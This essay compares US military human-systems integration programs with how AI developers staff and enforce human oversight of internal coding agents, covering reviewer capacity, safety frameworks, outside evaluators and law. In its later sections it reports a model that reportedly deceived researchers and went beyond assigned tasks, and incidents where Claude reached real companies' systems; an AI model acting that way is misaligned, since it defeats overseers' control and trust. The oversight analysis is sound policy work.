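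Booher concedes that the analysts also could not always identify which savings were directly due to HSI. Other features of the aircraft were new too, and a helicopter with fewer parts and digital electronics might need less maintenance even if its designers had not consulted mechanics.

HSI did change the Comanche's design, though. The Army originally wanted a single pilot, but a workload model predicted that one pilot would be overloaded at ten points in the planned missions, even with automation, and that a crew of two would never be overloaded. The Army switched to two seats, which was probably the right decision but made the helicopter more expensive to operate. It had told Congress that the new fleet would cost less than half as much to run as the old one. By 1988, after adding the second seat, it expected to save only about 20 percent. Good analysis of the human task can raise a program's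 costs by showing that the cheaper design would not work.

Booher's other cases vary in quality. McDonnell Douglas estimated that correcting five design problems on the Apache Longbow helicopter would save $16.8 million. Booher multiplied this by 16 to cover all 80 problems that the company considered suitable for such an analysis, and got $268.8 million. But one of Booher's charts labels the five problems "high payoff", and a single correction accounts for more than $10 million of the estimated savings, so the five are unlikely to be typical of the 80.

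The claim for the Fox, a vehicle that detects chemical and other contamination, is more modest and more believable. The Army cut the vehicle's crew from four to three, and the Fox failed its operational test. Specialists then spent four months and about $60,000 on modeling and a new workstation layout, which Booher says saved the program $2 million to $4 million. The evidence that the crew's work improved still comes from a simulation, which predicted missions would take 12 percent less time.

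### Software that its users accept

Evidence from hardware may not apply to software, because a program can change its software after users complain. Ratanaphruks (2026), in *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop*, scored ten defense software programs, most of them the Army's. Four of her framework's five equally weighted parts cover how the Pentagon bought the software and how the contractor developed it, including whether real users took part. The fifth covers how well the software served its users, which she judged from test reports, audits and press coverage.

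Programs with higher scores on the first four parts generally had better outcomes. The programs with the highest totals used newer, faster ways of buying software and worked with technology companies, either alone or alongside traditional contractors. This second finding is partly circular, because programs earn points for how they buy software. The comparison between the first four parts and the fifth is more informative.

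Traditional contractors built AFATDS, the Army system that coordinates artillery fire, but human factors specialists worked on it and soldiers gave feedback during development. It scored well on both development practice and outcomes. DCGS-A, an Army intelligence system, frustrated soldiers so much that they preferred commercial alternatives. Ratanaphruks reports that a later change of supplier and methods largely solved the problem. This before-and-after comparison is useful, although the Army changed several things at once.

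AFATDS is a qualified success. According to the U.S. Army's *AFATDS Gets an Upgrade*, the existing software is reliable but slow to update, and soldiers need something more intuitive. The U.S. Army's *From Vietnam to the future* reports that the 4th Infantry Division was already moving to the replacement software in September 2025. Soldier feedback is central to the new software too, so a score for "AFATDS" depends partly on which version is scored.

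Ratanaphruks acknowledges that her study relied on public information and found associations, not causes. Older programs have had more time to collect bad reviews, so newer ones may look better than they are. The augmented-reality headset program IVAS, one of her top three, would probably have had a lower outcome score before the company Anduril took it over.

Ratanaphruks is also the paper's only author, and anyone who scores both a program's methods and its results may let one judgment influence the other. She works for Renaissance Strategic Advisors, a consultancy whose clients include defense contractors. That is a reason to want a second scorer but not to assume bias, and she credits traditional contractors where they did well.

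### How far the evidence goes

To measure the effect of HSI on whole programs, researchers would need to compare similar programs that differed mainly in how much HSI they did, and none of these studies does that. The literature presents the F119 and the Comanche as models to follow, but has no matching set of programs that did the same work and failed. The studies also lack independent costing. Manufacturers and program offices supplied the records behind the largest savings claims, and the one outside estimate of the Comanche's maintenance was more than three times the figure used to calculate those savings.

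Good management is the hardest factor to rule out. A company that listens to mechanics probably also tests more, plans better and hires stronger engineers, as Pratt & Whitney seems to have done. A researcher who compared such a company with a careless one would credit HSI with the benefits of all these habits. The failures are also limited as evidence. The collision of the USS John S. McCain is strong evidence that neglecting a system's users can be disastrous, but it doesn't show how often the full HSI process would prevent such accidents.

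The case for individual design changes doesn't depend on any of this. If a mechanic can remove a part without first taking out two others, the job is easier, and anyone with a mock-up can confirm it. On the Apache Longbow, the MANPRINT team noticed that new brackets would have stopped the crew's seats from collapsing to absorb the force of a crash. The correction cost less than $10,000. We can reasonably conclude that studying people's tasks early finds real problems, some of them serious and cheap to fix. A developer should not expect a return of 44 times its investment, the ratio in Booher's summary of the Comanche, or assume that HSI will keep a project on schedule.

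An AI developer could also collect better evidence than the Pentagon has. Suppose the hypothetical alert-review team wants to know whether a redesigned screen helps. Software could randomly assign each alert to the old screen or the new one, so that every reviewer uses both and management quality is the same for each. If reviewers catch 80 percent of seeded cases with the old screen and 90 percent with the new one, the developer would need about 200 seeded cases per screen for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The staffing plan already includes 20 seeded cases a day, so the trial would take 20 days. It would test only one design change, not the whole process, but the developer could repeat it for each change to the training, the shift length or the information on the screen.

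## Why human-systems integration often failed in weapons programs

The Defense Department has had rules about HSI since the 1980s. Yet many programs began the work too late to affect the design, and some wrote the required plans without acting on them. Program managers had reasons to put HSI off, and the specialists who objected usually could not overrule them, which explains much more of this than ignorance does.

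### Four Navy ships

In 2003, GAO compared four ships that the Navy was developing or buying under the same general policy.

| Ship | Crew target | Early HSI work | What the Navy left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD(X) destroyer, later the Zumwalt | 95 to 150, as a key performance parameter | A full plan, plus one from each competing contractor | Little, but the small crew depended on immature technology |
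| T-AKE cargo ship | None | Analysis of crew jobs and of cargo handling inside the ship | The transfer of cargo to other ships at sea, which was its main mission |
| JCC(X) command ship | None | Three small contractor studies of the ship's crew | The commander's staff, who would also live aboard |
| LHA(R) amphibious assault ship | No more than the roughly 1,230 on the old ships | Very little | A comparison of crew sizes for the alternative designs |

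The T-AKE program did careful work on the less important part of the problem. The number of people at each transfer station was one of the main factors in crew size. But the ship had to exchange cargo with the whole fleet, so the Navy required its standard transfer equipment, and program officials considered the process outside their control. There was probably room to improve it, since the civilian-crewed Military Sealift Command, which was to operate the T-AKE, used 9 people at a station where the Navy used 20.

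Planners of the JCC(X), a proposed Navy command ship, considered staffs of 500 to 1,500, although existing command ships had staffs of 285 to 449. Nobody used HSI to work out how many people the commander needed. The Navy canceled the ship, partly because its estimated crew was too large.

The delays mattered because, by the Navy's estimate, decisions made up to the second milestone fix about 85 percent of a ship's lifetime cost. The JCC(X) and LHA(R) programs both planned to start their main HSI work after choosing a design, when much of their crew costs would already be settled.

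However, the 85 percent figure includes the effects of decisions about schedule and the number of ships, which HSI does not control. "Fixed" is also too strong a word. GAO estimated that the DD(X)'s small crew could save $18 billion across 32 ships, but the Navy built only three, and their crews grew.

### Managers could decide when to start

The Pentagon's acquisition rules of October 2002 told managers to develop an HSI strategy "early" without defining the word. The rules did not require managers to compare the human demands of alternative designs before choosing one. The Navy's more detailed guides recommended this comparison, but managers were free to ignore them.

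LHA(R) officials told GAO that it was not appropriate to start HSI while the ship was still a concept, and that they had no money for it. The Navy's own HSI experts considered the concept stage critical, but under the rules the officials' opinion prevailed.

### The savings went to someone else's budget

A Navy program manager must fund a ship's research, design and construction, while the Navy pays the crew from central accounts for decades after the ship is finished. Labor-saving equipment therefore raises the costs the manager is responsible for and lowers costs in another budget. Navy officials told GAO that this arrangement encouraged people to treat sailors as a "free resource".

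The LHA(R) had received only $20 million for research and development by the end of fiscal year 2002. Its managers hoped to borrow labor-saving technology from other new ships but had not identified any. GAO calculated that cutting the crew of 1,245 by a quarter would save nearly $1 billion over the life of one ship. GAO used the quarter as an illustration and did not show that the ship could operate with so few people. But even a far smaller saving would have covered a few million dollars of early analysis. The program would have had to pay for that analysis, though, while the savings went to the Navy's personnel accounts.

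An AI developer can easily create the same split. In the invented example, the teams that run coding agents benefit from every extra session, while the review team pays for the extra alerts from its budget. The developer could charge the $8.4 million annual cost of reviewers to the teams that run the agents, which comes to a little more than one cent for each of the year's 730 million sessions. It should charge by the session, because a charge for each alert would give those teams a reason to ask for a less sensitive monitor.

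### HSI offices could advise but not refuse

In 2003, several Pentagon and Navy offices reviewed programs' documents and gave advice on HSI, but none could require a program to follow it. The Navy's ship-buying command had created an HSI directorate in October 2002 to certify that new ships had suitable crews. It was unclear whether the directorate could stop a program, because the Navy had not decided how it would certify a ship, at what stage, or what would happen to a program that failed.

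The Defense Department accepted GAO's recommendations. The Navy promised a policy requiring HSI assessments from the first milestone, and the department endorsed a manpower-related key performance parameter for all new ships. Yet when the Navy later installed touchscreen steering on the USS John S. McCain, its leading human factors experts did not take part in specific reviews of the bridge system.

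Responsibility for HSI is also divided at the top. *Updates on Human Systems Integration Governance and Responsibilities for Department of Defense* (DeLuca, 2023) cites a law that puts the under secretary for acquisition in charge of coordinating HSI and a department directive that gives HSI policy to the under secretary for research and engineering. A steering committee with three chairs connects the various offices. This arrangement may work well enough for writing guidance, but it is less suited to stopping a program, because a manager who disagrees with one office can seek support from another.

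### Old procedures required large crews

Even when a program found a way to use fewer people, it often had to change rules that other parts of the Navy controlled. The DD(X) team took about 18 months to get agreement to cut the crew required for flight operations from 48 to 15. Navy practice also required about 11 people on watch on the bridge, while commercial ships had one on watch and another on standby.

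GAO treated the Navy's culture as an obstacle, which was fair for some rules. But some of the resistance that reformers blamed on tradition may have come from people who understood the workload better than the planners did. A warship's crew must also fight fires, repair damage and replace the injured, which a merchant crew rarely has to do on the same scale, and the Navy's "optimal manning" cuts harmed readiness.

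### Contracts left out the users

The previous section described Ratanaphruks's scores for ten software programs. Ratanaphruks also draws on earlier studies to identify three further causes. One is that the Pentagon often leaves human factors out of its requests for bids and its criteria for choosing a winner. If two companies compete on price and only one includes six months of user trials, its bid looks more expensive, and the buyer has no formal reason to prefer it. Companies are especially likely to skip human factors work when they offer a product they have already designed.

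Adding human-systems integration after a contract is signed costs extra because the contractor has not agreed to do it. Holness (2014), in *Characterization of Decision Making Behaviors Associated with Human Systems Integration (HSI) Design*, interviewed five Navy specialists about trade-offs on major aviation programs. In one case, the specialists checked the planned crew after the Navy had awarded the contract and found that the design added to the crew's workload. They then had to work out a remedy and the cost of modifying the contract. Specialists also described accepting contractors' estimates they doubted, because they had no better data.

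Gomez argues in *One way to improve defense acquisitions* that the Pentagon should consider human-systems integration when it selects a contractor. The competition for the F119 engine supports this, since both companies met the Air Force's maintenance requirements.

### Reviews came too rarely and specialists too late

Traditional programs concentrated their HSI checks around milestone reviews, which can be years apart, but a software team may change its product every few weeks. By the time reviewers learn that users find a screen confusing, the team may have built a dozen other features around it.

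The evidence that this spacing causes bad software is mostly indirect, but one Army project shows that more frequent contact with users can help catch serious problems. The Army had specialists test designs with users throughout the development of its software for directing artillery fire. According to DeLuca, they found and corrected two critical safety problems that could have led troops to fire on their own side. They also identified 33 user needs, which the program accepted for future versions.

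Ratanaphruks adds that large defense contractors often put human factors engineers in a systems or safety department to check compliance. They can report that a finished design breaks a rule but have little influence while designers are choosing between alternatives. In an extreme case, one contractor on the JCC(X) ship program reported that its HSI team had worked apart from the ship's systems engineers and had no contact with the ship's potential users or the Navy's HSI team.

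The specialists in Holness's interviews had more access, but they often started late. Two of the five cases concerned manpower, and in both the specialists were checking whether an existing crew estimate still suited the design, rather than making a real trade-off between people and equipment. Evidence of a workload problem already existed, but nobody asked for a formal analysis until someone added the problem to the program's list of risks. In the equipment cases, the eventual users seem to have suspected a problem before the specialists found it. Nobody had made contingency plans in any of the five cases.

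Specialists who found a problem also had to put considerable effort into persuading program managers that correcting it was worth the cost and delay, and they wanted better ways to calculate the savings. One tactic was to make a program milestone depend on addressing the problem. In one case, the team held a prototype trial at the same time as a technical review, and the program could not close the review until it had dealt with the major concerns from the trial.

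Holness acknowledges that five volunteers cannot represent naval aviation. The study also did not interview the program managers the specialists were trying to persuade. Still, the interviews give a rare account of how HSI decisions happen and match GAO's finding that specialists depended on persuasion.

### The Pentagon's own assessment

In April 2017, a working group from across the armed services began to assess what was wrong with HSI in the department. Monje (2018), in *Human Systems Integration (HSI) Capabilities-Based Assessment (CBA) Activities Update*, lists the five gaps it set out to close:

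- Specialists had no shared and maintained body of knowledge.
- The services used different definitions and standards.
- There was no established career field for HSI, and training was inadequate.
- Programs needed better tools for early analysis, including ways to put a dollar value on HSI recommendations.
- The HSI community did not explain its work consistently to the rest of the department.

The planned remedies included an industry standard for contractors, catalogs of courses and tools, and a marketing effort with new logos. Some of this was useful. Buyers could cite the standard in contracts, and Holness's interviews suggest that a specialist who can put a price on a design problem has a better chance of persuading a program manager.

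But the five gaps mainly concern what HSI specialists know and how they present themselves. None involves a lack of authority or the separation of a program's budget from later personnel costs, which GAO had identified 15 years earlier. The working group could write a standard and design a course, but presumably could not restructure the Navy's budget.

The department also strengthened its policy. DeLuca notes that the 2022 HSI instruction runs to 16 pages, whereas the section it replaced had two. The longer version gives managers many more specific duties, so they can less easily claim that they didn't know what to do. But it doesn't give HSI specialists the power to stop a program that neglects those duties.

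### Skipped, done on paper, or used to cut crews

These causes produce three kinds of failure, each of which needs a different remedy.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The program skips HSI | JCC(X) planners never analyzed how large a staff the commander needed | Require the analysis before anyone chooses a design |
| The program does HSI on paper | An LHA(R) document required HSI to find the best crew size but expected no change in personnel requirements | Give someone outside the program the power to refuse at a gate |
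| The program uses HSI mainly to cut crews | The Navy sent the Littoral Combat Ship to sea with too few sailors, who then slept too little | Test the smaller crew against a performance requirement before relying on it |

Human-systems integration that exists only on paper is the hardest failure to detect from outside, because the program has a plan, a specialist and a signed document. Reviewers can check for it by asking what the design team changed because of the analysis. If the team changed nothing on a complicated new system, either the first design was unusually good or nobody used the results.

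In its review, GAO encouraged the use of HSI to cut crews. It sensibly defined the right crew as the smallest one consistent with the mission, safety and human performance. But it judged the four programs largely by whether they had set ambitious crew-reduction targets, and it cited the DD(X) as the good example. A program manager can count the sailors on a plan but can't see their fatigue and mistakes until the ship goes to sea. If the crew limit is a formal requirement and the crew's performance is not, the manager has a strong reason to meet the limit even if performance suffers.

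The hypothetical AI developer would make this mistake if it set a target of 20 reviewers instead of 25 and treated the reduction as proof of good planning. It should accept the smaller team only if that team still escalates 90 percent of seeded serious cases in time.

### The program manager's case for waiting

Some of these failures happened because the analysis is hard to do early in a program, not because managers were careless. The equipment does not exist yet, and the plan for using it keeps changing. Analysts may have to estimate workload from an older system that differs greatly from the new one. The specialists Holness interviewed described all of these difficulties. Their equipment analyses took one to six months and a workload analysis took up to a year, so the design could change before the results arrived.

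An early answer can also do harm if people treat it as more certain than it is. The DD(X) program started HSI early, as the experts advised, but the Navy had to relax its initial goal of a 95-sailor crew. A manager who had waited would at least have avoided setting a goal that nobody knew was feasible.

Managers are also accountable for this year's cost and schedule. If they spend money on a human study and the program runs late, everyone can see the delay, while the accidents or extra maintenance that result from skipping the study may come 15 years later, when someone else is in charge.

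These are good reasons to delay detailed work, such as measuring how long a sailor takes to use a particular screen, but weaker reasons to delay a rough comparison of designs. The JCC(X) planners did not need a finished ship to ask why a commander's staff might double. Specialists can state their assumptions, give a range, and update it as the design settles. Even poor estimates are useful if they show early that one design needs 300 to 500 people and another needs 700 to 1,000.

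### The end of the old requirements system

*Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reported that in August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS, the 22-year-old joint requirements process. The process had few defenders. A 2025 opinion article in Breaking Defense criticized it for once taking 800 days to approve a single requirements document. Such delays also hurt HSI, because people are reluctant to reopen a requirement after a user trial if approval could take two years.

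Under the Department of Defense's order, a joint council ranks the forces' main operational problems each year, and the services approve most of their own requirements. The Joint Staff has 15 days to settle the few documents that still need joint approval. The services must look for low-value reviews and certifications to remove, and for ways to give acquisition staff more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost.

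The order does not mention HSI. The JCIDS manual was weak on the subject, but it did prompt every writer of a major requirements document to consider it. One service might now rank human performance higher than JCIDS ever did, while another might drop the prompt as paperwork. The separate HSI instruction still applies, but managers now have more of the latitude that GAO identified as an obstacle in 2003.

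Ratanaphruks is more hopeful about the recent reforms as a whole, which include the faster software pathway of 2020 and the portfolio executives introduced in 2025. She thinks shorter development cycles let users influence a design while it can still be changed, provided that the Pentagon also turns HSI policy into enforceable requirements. This is plausible for software, since shorter cycles directly address the problem of rare reviews. However, the requirements order does not make program managers bear the later cost of the people their systems need.

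### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 as an independent check on the services' weapons tests. It reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. It assesses whether a weapon is "suitable", which includes whether ordinary troops can operate and maintain it. If a program has neglected its users, this assessment may be the first time anyone outside the program documents the resulting problems.

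In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts by citing an internal review that found redundant and nonessential work. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

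GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. By GAO's count, the office had 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173, so the number per authorized civilian position rose from about three to nearly four. The increase in workload was probably larger than this, because Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support.

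In August 2026, members of the congressional armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), quotes GAO's finding that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" and cites its report that staff lost access to central test data for about two months. The letter comes from opponents of the cuts, and its figure of 126 civilian positions before the reorganization does not match GAO's 89. But the members reasonably complain that, by their account, the department had provided no analysis to justify the cuts as of May 2026.

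The letter also says that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Ratanaphruks had used such reports to judge how well software served its users, so their removal makes it harder for outsiders to learn whether a program's HSI worked.

The services still run their own operational tests, and some of the office's work may have been redundant. Faster programs could also get equipment to users sooner, which would expose some problems while they are cheap to fix. That benefit is greatest for software and smallest for equipment like ships, whose bunks and passageways are hard to move.

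However, the test office sees the fast programs least. In February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs on the Pentagon's rapid prototyping and fielding pathway, and GAO reported a concern that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational testing. Programs that used rapid prototyping tended to do better in Ratanaphruks's scores. Some of that advantage may be real, but programs with less independent testing also have fewer published faults.

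## Who could hold an AI developer to an oversight requirement

A defense contractor builds to the buyer's requirement, and the buyer can refuse the result. Even so, defense programs often sacrificed human performance to other priorities, partly because the Pentagon's HSI offices could only advise. An AI developer that uses its own model internally has no buyer. It writes the requirement, builds to it and judges whether it has succeeded. If its reviewers failed their test, the company could lower the threshold without having to tell anyone outside.

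Several groups could take on part of the buyer's role, but nobody outside the company can currently require it to have enough capable reviewers, check that it does, and stop internal use if it doesn't.

| Who | What they can demand | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal safety office | Whatever the company's leaders let it demand | Nearly everything | Release and internal use, while the leaders back it |
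| The public, through the company's safety framework | That the company keep its published promises | What the company publishes | Nothing directly |
| Outside evaluators | What their agreement with the company covers | Much of the internal evidence, with permission | Nothing |
| California | A published framework, and compliance with it | The framework, incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Nothing directly, though it can seek fines |
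| The European Union | Risk management for the most capable general-purpose models, and human oversight of "high-risk" systems | Documents and, if necessary, the model itself | Sale in the EU |
| A large customer | Anything it can negotiate | What the contract provides | Its own purchases |

### An office inside the company

Insiders can stop very expensive work when the company's leaders support them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went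 beyond its assigned tasks. A month earlier, OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards (eWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra depended on how the model behaved in alignment tests. Poor behavior in those tests is a good reason to withhold a model, but a better-behaved model could pass them and still produce more alerts than staff can review. OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help, so staff might have given it longer tasks and had more to read in each session.

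A gate at release also comes too late for oversight of internal use. Anthropic has an earlier gate, a review before internal deployment, which its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers in one section. The report also has an appendix on internal monitoring. The appendix's contents list includes a subsection on evaluating the automated monitor but none on evaluating the people who act on its alerts, though the report may cover them under another heading.

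An internal office also depends on the people it may need to refuse. Under version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework, a Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and the company's leaders made the decisions. The leaders who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra could instead have released it or lowered the standard it had to meet. The hypothetical developer could make it harder to overrule the office by requiring any executive who does so to give the board written reasons.

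### The published safety frameworks

Most leading developers publish a framework that sets out when they will strengthen safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies and identifies nine common elements, including capability thresholds, conditions for halting development, and accountability. Capacity for human oversight isn't one of the nine. The accountability element covers whether a company follows its own policy, not whether enough people are watching its agents.

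In the versions that METR compared, the gates of all three leading companies depended on what a model could do and which safeguards were in place:

- Anthropic (version 2.2) set capability thresholds, each with required safeguards.
- OpenAI (version 2) required safeguards before it deployed a model with "High" capability, and during development as well if the capability was "Critical".
- Google DeepMind (version 3.0) set "critical capability levels" for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment.

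These gates do have effects. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designated Astra as the company's first model with Critical cybersecurity capability, which meant the model needed stronger safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their rules since that comparison. The policy changes listed in Anthropic's August report concern two capability thresholds and the dates, redaction and governance of its risk reports. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting its framework and that its new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent. None of this suggests a gate based on oversight capacity, although the final text of OpenAI's framework or a newer version of Google DeepMind's could contain one.

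A framework that requires effective safeguards can fairly be read as already implying such a gate, because a monitor whose alerts nobody has time to read should not count as effective. But this reading relies on whoever judges effectiveness, and that person does not have to check how many reviewers there are.

Capability thresholds also can't detect a shortage of reviewers caused by heavier use. Suppose the invented developer quadruples its sessions without changing the model. The model crosses no threshold, but the review work rises from 100 hours a day to 400. The framework could instead tie a gate to review capacity, for example by forbidding staff to run more than 2 million sessions a day until the reviewers had passed their seeded-case test at the higher load.

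A company can also withdraw a promise it has made only to itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objected that the third version of Anthropic's policy had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when the science is immature, and a badly chosen numerical requirement could do harm, but a defense contractor that wants flexibility has to ask the buyer for it.

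OpenAI may soon have a better place for an oversight requirement. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI is still writing the framework and could require each safety case to include the number of responders on call and the results of their latest test.

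### Outside evaluators

Third-party evaluators now see more inside the company than any other outsiders do. METR, the nonprofit that tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and has been willing to disagree publicly. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

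The review most relevant to oversight, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October. It assessed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

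Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review or redact it, though it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

The terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the team has six people and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

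OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first assessors, with protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Google has had less intensive scrutiny of this kind. It took part with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot that METR began in February and described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could not veto that report, but METR did not design the pilot to hold them robustly to account.

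Better access has not given evaluators the power to stop anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a weapons program, a finding like this would go to an official who could refuse to approve the next stage. METR could only publish it, nearly four months after 15 July.

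Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The last point weakens Amodei's earlier comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, since a bank supervisor works for a government that can penalize the bank.

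Gyges is right about authority but too dismissive of the rest. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that their own search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the set contained the fourth of the incidents in which Claude had reached real companies' systems. The incident dated from January. METR did not find the incident and had no power to order the search, but Anthropic's staff looked again because an outsider was going to read the material.

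Evaluators also need definite claims to evaluate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. OpenAI has made at least one such claim, that its system for research workloads stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

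An evaluator could check the 35-second requirement with a stopwatch, but it covers only the equipment, because the time starts when somebody gives the instruction. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours to reach that point.

Evaluators could check a human-performance requirement without first settling how to measure misalignment, because the requirement is a claim about people. For the invented team, METR or a similar organization could choose the 61 seeded cases, watch the reviewers work through the surge, and publish the number of misses. The test would take a few weeks and require the company's cooperation. The company could still ignore a failure, but it couldn't quietly change the threshold afterwards.

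### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator gets much of its information from employees, so what they are allowed to tell it matters. In October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI says it fired the three for a breach of trust after its investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denies that the firings concerned safety or speaking out, and it has not publicly described the information.

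The three dismissed researchers believe that OpenAI put its corporate interests first. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. All three fear that what the company has said about their dismissal has discouraged open disagreement about safety.

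The public evidence does not show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. Whatever happened, an OpenAI employee deciding whether to tell an evaluator about a problem now has reason to keep quiet.

A developer can reduce that risk by setting out beforehand which subjects staff may discuss with evaluators, who decides doubtful cases, and how quickly. OpenAI's November protocols cover discussions with employees. For the invented team, the agreement should at least let a reviewer tell the evaluator, without asking a manager for permission, that the queue is too long or that someone has discouraged escalations.

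### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the law that deals most directly with human oversight. It requires providers of AI systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, explains that this includes instructions on how the system works and mechanisms that help overseers decide when to intervene. Overseers must be able to stop or override the system, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For some biometric identification, two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. Organizations that use high-risk systems must give overseers enough training, authority and support.

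Article 14 covers several HSI domains, including training and equipment design, but it sets no error rate, time limit or number of overseers per case. A provider could supply a stop button and a good manual, and the overseer could still miss half the errors.

Most companies probably don't have to comply yet. When the EU passed the Act in 2024, it set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for those in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

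Even when it applies, Article 14 will not directly cover the invented developer's agents. The Act classifies systems as high-risk by their use, and its list includes medical devices, law enforcement and hiring, but not writing a company's own software. The Act also exempts research and testing on a system before it goes on the market or into service. If the developer used the same model to choose among job applicants in Europe, Article 14 would cover that use, but not the agents with access to the company's code.

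The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that could pose "systemic" risks, and companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the text METR quotes, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk by model capabilities and may add other measures. The code therefore largely repeats the approach of the companies' own frameworks.

Another part of the code is closer to HSI, requiring signatories' management to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risk have adequate resources, including staff. An EU official could reasonably ask whether 25 reviewers are adequate for 400 alerts a day, but the code sets no test for adequacy. A model used only within a company may also fall outside these rules. For models on the European market, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and restrict or withdraw it.

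California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more directly. Large frontier developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and must send the state summaries of their assessments. They must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, as METR quotes the law, so the state can penalize a company for breaking its own framework. If the invented developer put its 90 percent threshold in that framework, the threshold would be this field's closest equivalent to a contract requirement.

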